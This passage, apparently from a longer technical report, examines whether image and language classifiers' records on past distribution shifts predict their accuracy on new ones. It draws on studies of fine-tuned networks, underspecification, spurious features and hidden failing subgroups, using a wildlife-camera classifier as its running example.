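| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Frames from ImageNet videos | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet videos, worst of several neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YouTube videos, worst of several neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

A model's record on corrupted images predicts almost nothing about how it will handle a newly collected set of photographs, but it predicts much more about how it will handle video. The link is strongest on video tests that count a model as wrong if it misclassifies any frame in a group of nearly identical ones, which is close to what an adversarial attack does. Robustness seems to carry over when two shifts test models in similar ways. Even on these video tests, though, the link with adversarial attacks comes mainly from models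 trained to resist them.

The correlation between handling one shift and handling another is much weaker after controlling for accuracy. Gu and colleagues had found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy on pictures with altered colours. Taori and colleagues, who controlled for accuracy, got between 0.1 and 0.5 for similar comparisons. They suggest that the earlier figure was high partly because accurate models do well on both tests, though they had also cleaned the video data more carefully. Training one of their networks on pictures with altered colour saturation helped it handle that change but barely helped on video. It lost 1 point when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, and 18 points on the video test, compared with 19.

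These correlations are between synthetic shifts and natural ones. The agency has results from three natural shifts and wants to predict a fourth, and the study has only scattered evidence on that. Extra training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. NoisyStudent was 1.1 points above the norm on ImageNet-V2 and 2.4 and 7.4 points above it on the two neighbouring-frame tests. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection of 300 million images was 0.2 points below the norm on ImageNet-V2. DeepAugment, a method that trains on distorted pictures, did very well on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Combined with a second such method, it put one network 11.2 points above the norm there, but DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

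Small residuals are also hard to measure. Most of those on ImageNet-V2 are under one percentage point, and a score near 80% on its 10,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Some of that error cancels because all the models are tested on the same pictures, but the rest still biases the correlations towards zero. The ImageNet-V2 results therefore don't exclude a modest underlying link.

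### Records on related domains

The best evidence in favour of track records comes from Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine network architectures already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a new task) to produce more than 31,000 networks. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate, the length of training, the alterations applied to the training images, and whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer.

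The study used 36 datasets grouped into ten tasks. Datasets within a task share the same classes but differ in some other way, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. Each network was trained on one dataset and tested on the others in that task, which gave 172 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar dataset. Every score in a record therefore comes from one fixed network, as the agency's scores do.

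Plots of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for each pair showed four patterns. In some plots, the points formed a rising line. In others, they formed a vertical line because networks with almost the same ID accuracy differed widely after the shift. A horizontal line near zero meant that nothing the networks had learned carried over, and a scatter with no trend meant that ID and OOD accuracy were unrelated. The pattern depended mostly on the task.

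| Task | What differs between domains | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, Office-Home | Photographs, drawings and other styles | Rising line |
| Satellite, cell and many-camera wildlife images from WILDS | Region and year, experiment, camera | Rising line |
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | Rising or vertical line |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | Rising or vertical line |
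| SVIRO | Simulated interiors of ten cars | Vertical line |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Vertical line |
| Terra Incognita | Four of Beery's camera locations | Horizontal line or cloud |

They never saw a falling line, although Damien Teney and co-authors later found some on real data.

The two wildlife tasks gave very different results. In Terra Incognita, each network trained at a single location. DeiT, the architecture with the lowest average error in the study, misclassified 12.7% of images from that location and 66.1% of images from other locations. In the WILDS wildlife task, networks trained on images from many cameras, and DeiT's error was 27.5% on those cameras and 28.9% on new ones. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the agency, whose classifier trained at only a few sites, should be wary of assuming that the pattern found for networks trained at hundreds of sites applies to its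 own.

Wenzel and colleagues then compared possible predictors of OOD accuracy. For each pair of datasets, they computed the rank correlation between each predictor and OOD error across networks. They averaged the correlations so that each task counted equally, which kept SVIRO, the source of 90 of the 172 pairs, from dominating the result. ID error had an average correlation of 0.49 with OOD error, the highest of any measure taken on familiar data. Error on artificially corrupted images followed at 0.44. To see what each measure added to ID error, they fitted a straight line from ID error to OOD error and correlated the measure with the residuals. That correlation was 0.01 for error on corrupted images, so testing on such images added almost no information about OOD error beyond what ID error provided.

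Accuracy on real domains was a much better predictor. For the six tasks with more than two domains, Wenzel and colleagues predicted a network's accuracy on a new domain from its average accuracy on the other domains it had not trained on. For a network trained on photographs, for example, average accuracy on paintings and cartoons would predict accuracy on sketches. This average was the strongest predictor they found, and they call choosing models by it the most reliable selection procedure they considered. It kept substantial information after the adjustment for ID error, so earlier shifts helped predict a new one beyond what ID accuracy already implied.

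Their adjustment probably understates the effect because it removes ID error from the score they want to predict but not from the predictor. The result is a semi-partial correlation. If all the plain correlations are 0.9, as in the earlier example, the partial correlation is 0.47 and the semi-partial correlation is only 0.21.

An opposite error is possible when ID accuracy is a poor measure of ability. On SVIRO, the architectures' average ID errors were only 1.4% to 4.7%, too low to tell good networks from better ones, while their OOD errors were above 20%. A harder test on another car might then be informative only because it measures the same general ability more finely. Wenzel and colleagues doubt that saturation explains the vertical lines, because the same architectures should then come out on top every time, and the order looked largely random across pairs of datasets. The extra test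 helps someone choose a network either way, but the distinction matters for whether "handling shifts" is a trait that a model can have.

A factor analysis in the same paper seems to be evidence for such a trait. It reduced 16 measures of each network to four underlying factors, one of which appeared only in the OOD measures. However, the analysis pooled networks from all ten tasks. Some tasks have harder shifts than others, and that alone could produce an OOD-only factor.

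A network's record on ImageNet's variants added little to predictions of how it would handle shifts in later tasks, although its general quality did help. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy, measured before fine-tuning, was among the best predictors left after adjusting for ID error. Accuracy on the variants added little to it because the two were almost perfectly linearly related across the nine architectures.

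### Records within a training run

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* found no such regularity for language models. The researchers fine-tuned two families of openly available models, OPT (four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (three sizes from 7 to 32 billion), on natural language inference. Each fine-tuning run used only 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions. They then tested the models on all eight datasets, seven of them unfamiliar. They removed the "neutral" cases, which left a yes-or-no task where guessing scores 50%.

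Some of the unfamiliar datasets are ordinary collections, such as SciTail, which uses questions from science exams, and WNLI, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to. Others, including ANLI, HANS and PAWS, are designed to expose weaknesses in models. HANS tests whether models rely on three simple shortcuts, and PAWS pairs sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

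The largest models of the two families had similar scores on SNLI after training on 128 of its examples, but very different ones elsewhere (all figures in per cent):

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE (general inference) | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
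| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

Someone choosing a model by its record on MNLI and SciTail would have favoured OPT, but OPT performed no better than chance on PAWS, 20 points behind OLMo2.

The main analysis compares checkpoints of the same model, which are copies saved at successive points in fine-tuning. The researchers scored each checkpoint on all eight datasets. For each unfamiliar dataset, they used a fitted curve to set the expected score at a given in-domain accuracy, then computed partial correlations across checkpoints. A positive correlation means that when a model does better than expected on one unfamiliar dataset, given its current in-domain accuracy, it also tends to do better than expected on another.

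Some of these partial correlations were strongly positive and others negative. The sign for a given pair of datasets could differ between models. Larger models did not show stronger correlations, and training on MNLI rather than SNLI made no consistent difference. Using straight lines instead of curves barely affected the results.

The paper recommends assessing generalisation on several unfamiliar test sets. That is good advice, but part of the disorder may come from test sets on which the models had learned almost nothing. With 128 MNLI examples, every size of OPT scored between 46% and 54% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. Accuracy this close to chance can change for reasons that have little to do with generalisation. For example, if a model drifts towards answering "yes", its accuracy rises on a test set where most answers are "yes" and falls on one where most are "no", so the residuals on the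 two correlate negatively. The paper does not test this explanation, which would not account for OLMo2 32B because that model scored well above chance on all three datasets.

The researchers acknowledge that they studied a single task, used no model above 32 billion parameters, and could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test data during pretraining. Both model families are also weak by the standards of late 2026, so current models may behave differently.

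### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in which models they compare. The networks in Wenzel and colleagues differ in architecture, training data and fine-tuning, so some could easily be consistently more robust than others. Checkpoints from one run share all three. Robustness gained from pretraining is the same in every checkpoint, so it cannot contribute to the correlation, which can reflect only the effect of a few more steps of fine-tuning, plus noise. Successive checkpoints also resemble each other, and with three runs per setting there are far fewer independent observations than checkpoints.

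The first study is therefore more relevant to a buyer choosing between two finished models, and the second to an engineer deciding when to stop fine-tuning. The negative result for language models shows that changes in one model's performance on one dataset are a poor guide to changes in its performance on others. It doesn't show that a difference between OPT and OLMo2 on one dataset fails to predict a difference on another.

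The image tasks also differed from the language study in their domains. In the image tasks, the past domains and the one to be predicted came from the same collection, such as ten car interiors or six styles of picture, and often varied along one dimension. In the language study, several test sets were designed to make particular shortcuts fail, and a model can stop relying on one shortcut but still rely on another. The agency's camera sites look more like the image domains, provided that the new site differs from the old ones in the same ways that the old ones differ from each other.

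Averaging accounts for some of the gap too. Suppose a model's residuals on any two domains correlate at r. Its average residual over k domains then correlates with its residual on a new domain at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, one earlier domain gives a correlation of 0.30, averaging two gives 0.37, and averaging eight gives 0.48. On SVIRO, with ten cars, Wenzel and colleagues could average over eight, while *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* correlated single test sets. Averages make a weak tendency easier to see, but they can also hide tendencies that run in opposite directions. The image study reports means over many pairs of datasets, and some pairs could be at zero or below even when the mean is positive.

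To settle the question for current language models, a study would need to test many finished models on many unfamiliar datasets and measure ID accuracy for each. No study has done this yet. The evidence that robustness is a lasting trait comes mainly from fine-tuned image classifiers tested on related domains.

### Similar and dissimilar shifts

If robustness carries over mainly between similar shifts, the effect should be visible in comparisons between tasks. Wenzel and colleagues publish the average ID and OOD errors of their nine architectures on each task, which is enough for a rough check. The table below shows how the architectures' OOD errors correlate across three tasks, before and after subtracting the OOD error predicted by a linear fit to ID error.

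| Pair of tasks | Correlation of OOD errors | Correlation of residuals |
|---|---|---|
| PACS and Office-Home | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| PACS and VLCS | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| Office-Home and VLCS | 0.60 | −0.18 |

PACS and Office-Home both move a network between photographs and artwork, while VLCS moves it between collections of photographs. The architectures that performed unusually well under a change of style in one task tended to do so in the other, but they had no such advantage on VLCS, where only the source of the photographs changes. ResNet-50 had the second-highest OOD error on PACS (49.9%) but the lowest on VLCS (32.5%). With only nine architectures, even the 0.62 could be due to chance, so these figures only illustrate the idea.

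The direction of a shift can also matter. In the same study, accuracy on corrupted images predicted OOD accuracy better for networks trained on artificial images and tested on real ones than for networks trained on real images and tested on artificial ones.

Evidence about training methods is more divided. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used datasets with several labelled attributes, such as an object's shape, colour and size, to build three kinds of shift. In the first, an attribute goes along with the right answer in training but not in testing. For example, every square in the training data might be red. In the second, some values of an attribute are rare in training, and in the third they are missing. They tested 26 methods on each kind of shift alone and in combination, and also on three real datasets. In total,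 the study covered 168 pairs of training and test data and over 100,000 models.

In one study, a method that improved generalisation on one kind of shift tended to help on the others, even if it was designed for only one. Simple alterations to the training images worked best overall, beating techniques built specifically for robustness. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when a severe shift occurred with milder ones, the milder ones added little difficulty.

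That is encouraging for anyone relying on a record of simple shifts, but a method can help everywhere just by making models more accurate in general, which a partial correlation controls for. Wenzel and colleagues found that altering the training images usually raised accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Other comparisons found less consistency. DomainBed's rankings of methods reversed from one camera location to another. OoD-Bench, a 2022 benchmark by Ye and colleagues, sorted datasets by how much they involve two types of shift, new kinds of input and misleading correlations. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the finding that methods that beat standard training on one type often do poorly on the other. These findings need not contradict the 2025 result, because a method may help on average across many constructed shifts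 and still underperform on a particular dataset, which is what a user deploying one model at one site faces.

### Stronger and weaker shifts

The next shift may be a more severe version of a familiar one. Li, Hong and colleagues studied this case by adding random noise to pictures of handwritten digits in ten steps, each raising the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They trained networks on clean digits and on the first noise level, using standard training and more than 20 methods intended to improve generalisation, then tested the networks at every level.

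Each row of the table gives the average results, in per cent, for the three networks with the highest accuracy at level 4 among the 20 trained by one method. The methods tested include Spectral Decoupling, CAD and Mixup.

| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, standard | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
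| ResNet-50, standard | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, Spectral Decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |

ResNet-50s trained with standard training and with Spectral Decoupling were less than half a point apart at level 4, but almost 22 points apart two levels later. Results up to level 4 would not have predicted this gap. A method's record on one network also did not predict how it would do on another. Mixup was one of the two best methods in the table for the small network, but by far the worst of the three for ResNet-50.

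Picking the best three networks at level 4 slightly inflates their scores there, but that can't explain drops of 20 or 40 points. The researchers examined which parts of a picture influenced the small networks' answers. A network with standard training relied on small local details, while one trained with CAD relied more on the digit's overall shape. Both strategies work on clean digits, but noise destroys the details first, and a network that depends on them then fails abruptly. The differences were smaller in larger networks but did not disappear. A similar pattern appeared when the researchers darkened small colour photographs and added the grain typical of low light, a more realistic shift that camera traps encounter at night.

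Success on a severe shift does not guarantee success on a mild one either. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also coped with the noise levels in between, but networks trained on upright and steeply rotated digits could do worse on slight rotations than networks that had never seen a rotated digit. With the darkened photographs, adding moderately dark pictures to the training data helped at all milder levels, but adding the darkest ones reduced accuracy at mild levels and even on normal pictures.

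CLIP's excellent record on some distribution shifts did not extend to all others. The model, which OpenAI trained on a vast number of captioned images, scored far higher on several ImageNet variants than other models with the same ImageNet accuracy, an advantage known as effective robustness. Li, Hong and colleagues kept its image-processing layers fixed and trained a new final layer to read clean handwritten digits. It then matched ordinary networks trained from scratch on clean digits, but at the first noise level, the ResNet-50 version fell more than 40 points behind them. On rotated digits, CLIP was only slightly worse than those networks at mild angles and much better at steep ones. The researchers suspect the difference comes from the training data, because pictures on the web often show things at an angle but seldom contain that sort of noise.

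## How a good record can hide reliance on misleading cues

A classifier can do well on every earlier shift by relying on a cue that happened to keep working. Suppose the conservation agency is choosing between two classifiers for telling coyotes from bobcats. One uses the animal's shape and is correct 80% of the time at every site. The other uses the background, because coyotes at the earlier sites mostly crossed open ground and bobcats mostly kept to the scrub. It is correct 95% of the time at site 1, 90% at site 2 and 85% at site 3, but only 10% at site 4, where the two species have swapped habitats. A cue that predicts the answer in some domains but fails or misleads in others is called a spurious feature.

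The table adds a third classifier, which uses the background in a random half of the pictures and shape in the rest. All the figures are invented.

| Accuracy (%) | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Half and half | 87.5 | 85 | 82.5 | 45 |
| Background | 95 | 90 | 85 | 10 |

The background classifier ranks first at all three earlier sites. Its scores fall from site to site, but extending that trend would give a forecast of 80% at site 4, where it scores 10%.

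Comparing the classifiers with a trend line gives no warning either. If site 1 is the familiar data, the three classifiers lie exactly on a rising line at sites 2 and 3, so none has any effective robustness. Each extra point of accuracy at site 1 goes with an extra 0.67 points at site 2 and 0.33 at site 3. At site 4 the classifiers again lie exactly on a line, but it slopes downwards, and accuracy falls by 4.67 points for each extra point at site 1.

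Ordinary training would probably produce the background classifier. If the species are equally common and the two cues err independently, the background is right in 69% of the cases where the cues conflict at the earlier sites. An algorithm that maximises accuracy on pictures from those sites will therefore follow the background whenever the cues conflict.

The shape classifier does better only at sites where the background indicates the correct label less than 80% of the time. Adding twenty more sites where the background does so 85% of the time would therefore make the agency more confident in the wrong choice.

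The agency could check for one warning sign without labels by running both classifiers on the new photographs. The two disagree on 23%, 26% and 29% of the photographs at the earlier sites, and on 74% at site 4. From this increase, the agency would know that something had changed, but not which classifier to believe.

Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of coloured digits, has the same structure. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* describes how 25% of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that relies on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label better than that in two of the domains, but the relationship reverses in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth domain. When colour in the new domain had the usual relationship with the label but was less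 reliable, accuracy in the worst domain stayed far below accuracy in a typical one. When the relationship was reversed in the new domain, most of that gap closed. So one past domain in which the cue reverses can be more useful than several in which it only weakens.

A classifier can perform perfectly in every past domain and still fail in the next. *Counterfactual Supervision-Based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* constructs a case in which a classifier based on a spurious feature makes no errors in two training domains and is wrong every time in a third. Invariant risk minimization, a training method meant to select features that have the same relation to the answer in every domain, can still select this one because it worked perfectly in both training domains.

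### Models that differ only in their random seed

In the coyote example, the misleading cue works better on the training data. Often, though, several cues work about equally well, and chance determines which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with nearly the same ID performance. If those models rely on different cues, an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, can determine how the network behaves after a shift.

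They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does β = 0.15 with D = 20. Both pairs of values fit the early counts equally well, but the share of the population infectious at the peak is about 6% with the 5-day infection and about 30% with the 20-day infection.

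To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. They then tested every copy on ObjectNet and on ImageNet pictures with severe artificial corruptions.

| Test set | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
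|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The copies score almost the same on ImageNet, but on some corruptions their scores vary ten or twenty times as much. A copy that did unusually well on one corruption was not noticeably more likely to do well on another. The 95% confidence intervals for those correlations all included zero, but they are wide because there are so few networks, so moderate correlations remain possible. Still, these results give little support for using performance on one shift to choose between copies that will face a different one.

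Models with similar scores can also behave differently. The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but pairs of them gave different answers on an average of 51% of its pictures, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

The paper's medical example is closer to the agency's position. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On those four, two of the copies gave probabilities that matched the true rates of disease about equally well, but on a fifth type the two differed markedly. Accuracy also varied more among the ten copies on the new camera. That test set had only 287 photographs, but the researchers concluded that its small size probably could not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). A hospital with good results from the first four cameras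 would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All the copies were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

Underspecification affects linear models as well as neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster with little effect on its accuracy for British people, who made up most of the training data. The choice affected accuracy more for other groups. Across the 1,000 models, performance on British participants had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with performance on non-British participants. The weak correlation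 is partly to be expected, because the models differed little in performance on familiar data.

A theoretical result in the paper shows the role of chance. For a simple kind of network with random first-layer weights, a small shift can triple the error of one trained copy while barely affecting another with the same in-distribution error. Which shift does this depends on the random weights of the affected copy. A good record therefore offers limited reassurance about a retrained copy, even if the developer keeps the data and training method the same.

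### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

Underspecification leaves a model's OOD accuracy partly to chance. The problem is worse in the coyote example, where choosing the model with the best ID accuracy gives the worst result at site 4. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) call this misspecification in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They looked for it in real data, where Wenzel and colleagues had never seen OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose.

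Teney and colleagues concentrated on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found ID accuracy to be a poor guide to OOD accuracy. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. They froze every layer except the last, then retrained the last layer from scratch with ten new seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy, mostly because of differences in the number of passes. The differences in ID accuracy were small, and for some networks the trend is visible only in enlarged plots.

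To cover a wider range, they trained classifiers in groups of 24 and penalised each group for relying on the same features:

L = L_classification + λ × L_diversity

L_diversity = Σ_x Σ_(i<j) ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

Here h is the list of features that the frozen network extracts from an image x, and the gradient ∇g_i(h) measures how much the top score of classifier i changes when each feature changes. Two classifiers that rely on the same features have gradients pointing in similar directions, which makes the dot product large, so the penalty pushes the classifiers towards different features. Teney and colleagues trained 24,000 more classifiers with this method, and the trend became obvious. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

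They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they sampled too narrow a set of models. To show this, they plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten underlying networks in one graph. The falling trends vanished, leaving a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported, because the large differences in OOD accuracy between networks hid the trend within each one. Testing many architectures doesn't necessarily help, since different architectures often learn the same cues. Keeping only the models with the highest ID accuracy makes a trade-off impossible to detect, because it excludes models with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy.

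The criticism is fair, but nobody would normally deploy classifiers trained with a diversity penalty. For a buyer choosing among finished models from standard training, the narrower sample may be more relevant. The finding matters more to developers, who can stop training earlier or change the method.

Teney and colleagues also found falling patterns without the penalty on four of five further datasets. The patterns were especially clear on waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and on a collection of research papers from different years. They admit that it is hard to estimate how often such cases occur.

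A small linear model in the paper shows where the trade-off comes from. With one stable feature x and one spurious feature s, it is

y = γx + ε

s = y + αδ

where y is the quantity to predict and ε and δ are independent noise. The coefficient γ is the same in every domain, while α, which sets how noisy the spurious feature is, changes. Teney and colleagues prove that if α changes enough, adding a spurious feature to a model lowers its ID error and raises its OOD error.

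For example, let γ = 1 and let x, ε and δ each have a variance of 1. A model that uses only x has a mean squared error of 1 in every domain. If α = 0.5 in the training data, the best model with both features predicts 0.2x + 0.8s and has an error of only 0.2. In a new domain its error is

0.04 + 0.64α²

which comes to 5.8 when α = 3. But the error stays below 1 until α passes about 1.22. A developer who tested both models in domains where α was 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 would see the model with the spurious feature win every time. The feature doesn't have to reverse to cause trouble, as the background did at site 4. It only has to become noisy enough.

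### What a shift must do to expose a cue

These examples suggest that most shifts will not reveal whether a model relies on a spurious feature. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a shift reveals this reliance only if the relation between the spurious feature and the answer reverses in the new data or becomes weak enough compared with the noise. In the coyote example, the background must indicate the right answer less than 80% of the time. In the linear example, α must exceed 1.22.

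Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, apply this idea to the standard test suites. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test for reliance on spurious features but its shifts do not make that reliance harmful. When a shift does make it harmful, models that rely more on a spurious feature gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy, so the two accuracies cannot have a strong positive correlation. A benchmark that shows such a correlation is therefore probably misspecified. Most of the leading datasets they checked show one.

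The argument has two limits. First, it needs models that differ in how much they rely on the feature. If every model relied on the background equally and they differed only in other skills, the line could still rise while the background was hurting all of them. Second, the absence of a line is weak evidence, because a very severe shift or underspecification can also remove it.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing the model at a second hospital whose collapsed-lung patients already had tubes would add another good result to its record. The failure would appear only among untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis. To build better tests, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural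 interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that break old associations.

Misspecification could help explain a puzzling result from DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that standard training did as well as methods designed for unfamiliar domains. Ignoring spurious features gives a method no advantage if relying on them does no harm on the test data. *OoD Bench* (2022) supports this explanation, noting that much research had used datasets dominated by new kinds of input instead of misleading correlations. But misspecification can't be the whole explanation, because DomainBed includes Colored MNIST, where the correlation between colour and label reverses. The specialised methods did no better there when the researchers chose models without using the test domain.

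Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on what it is used for. A benchmark with a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is good evidence about further shifts of the same kind. If site 4 resembles the first three sites, the agency should want the model with the highest ID accuracy, whatever cues it uses. But success on such shifts does not show that the model ignores the background.

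### Failures hidden inside an average

A rising line for a whole test set can also hide a falling one for part of it. Suppose that 70% of the pictures at a new site show animals in clear daylight and 30% show them at night or half hidden. A weaker model gets 70% of the daylight pictures right and 60% of the others. A stronger model gets 90% and 40%. Overall, the stronger model scores 75% and the weaker one 67%, even though the stronger model is 20 points worse on the pictures of animals at night or half hidden.

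Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups without knowing in advance what they have in common. It works as follows:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the familiar data, up to 4,200 for one dataset, and measure each model's ID accuracy.
2. Run every model on every OOD example and record a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
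3. Choose how many examples, S, the subset should contain.
4. Search for the S examples that make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.
5. Repeat for other values of S.

Trying every possible subset would take far too long. The researchers therefore give each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights gradually to minimise

correlation(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

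where the second term keeps the total weight close to S. They compute the correlation on the probit scale.

At camera location L46 in Terra Incognita, the correlation across models was 0.89 on all 6,122 pictures and −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000. The pictures left out of the subset tended to resemble the training data, for example by showing bobcats centred in the frame in daylight. The subset included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

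For the chest X-rays, the researchers trained models on four collections to detect whether an image shows anything abnormal, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation was 0.85 on the full test set but negative on a subset of 55,000 X-rays, about three quarters of the total.

The table gives the largest subset the researchers report for each dataset, plus the smaller one for Terra Incognita. The rank correlations, in brackets, are less sensitive to a few extreme models.

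| Dataset | Full OOD set | Correlation on full set (rank) | Subset | Correlation on subset (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 (0.84) | 55,000 | −0.46 (−0.32) |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 (0.90) | 25,000 | −0.96 (−0.73) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 (0.81) | 35,000 | −0.54 (−0.28) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 (0.48) | 60,000 | −0.62 (0.28) |
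| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 (0.60) | 1,000 | −0.77 (−0.22) |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 (0.60) | 1,500 | −0.40 (−0.54) |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 (0.61) | 800 | −0.33 (−0.43) |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 (0.67) | 250 | −0.30 (0.35) |

The researchers say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. That is true for the online comments and for the X-rays, where a slightly smaller subset of 50,000 has a rank correlation of −0.87. But it isn't true for PACS or hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so a few unusual models must account for the negative figure. On Terra Incognita, the correlation falls from 0.89 to −0.77, but the rank correlation falls less, from 0.60 to −0.22, and −0.22 is not clearly different from zero.

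### Searching for failure

A search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation can find one by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested their subsets on models they had not used to find them. They used 60% of the models to select the subset, 20% to tune the search and the remaining 20% to measure the correlations they report. A subset that merely exploited accidents in the first group of models should not have produced strong negative correlations in the last group. For the X-rays, they also selected the subset using some families of architecture and tested it on others. The correlation weakened but remained negative.

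Random subsets of the same size as those OODSelect chose had strong positive correlations, much like the full sets. A second comparison, with the examples that models misclassified most often, tested whether OODSelect was simply finding difficult or wrongly labelled cases. This comparison is uninformative for the smallest subsets, where the correlation is often exactly zero, presumably because every model gets every example wrong. It is more convincing for larger subsets. The 50,000 X-rays misclassified most often had a correlation of 0.80, while the 50,000 that OODSelect chose had a correlation of −0.83.

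Label errors may still contribute. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to be marked wrong on it. Among the 2,500 to 10,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation was between −0.30 and −0.44, which is consistent with such errors. OODSelect's subsets of the same sizes had correlations of −0.95 or lower, so label errors are unlikely to be the main cause.

The controls therefore make it unlikely that the result is an accident of the particular models. They don't show that it extends to new images, because the researchers tested the last group of models on the same examples they had selected with the first. A hospital would need to recognise which new patients belong to the affected group, but OODSelect only lists past patients. The X-ray subset contains more patients in a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs (68%, compared with 61%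 in the full set), and it differs in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences give some indication of who is affected, but they don't identify the cue that misled the models. The researchers also asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, and got answers such as "frost" and "motion blur" for the camera traps, but they did not find the method reliable.

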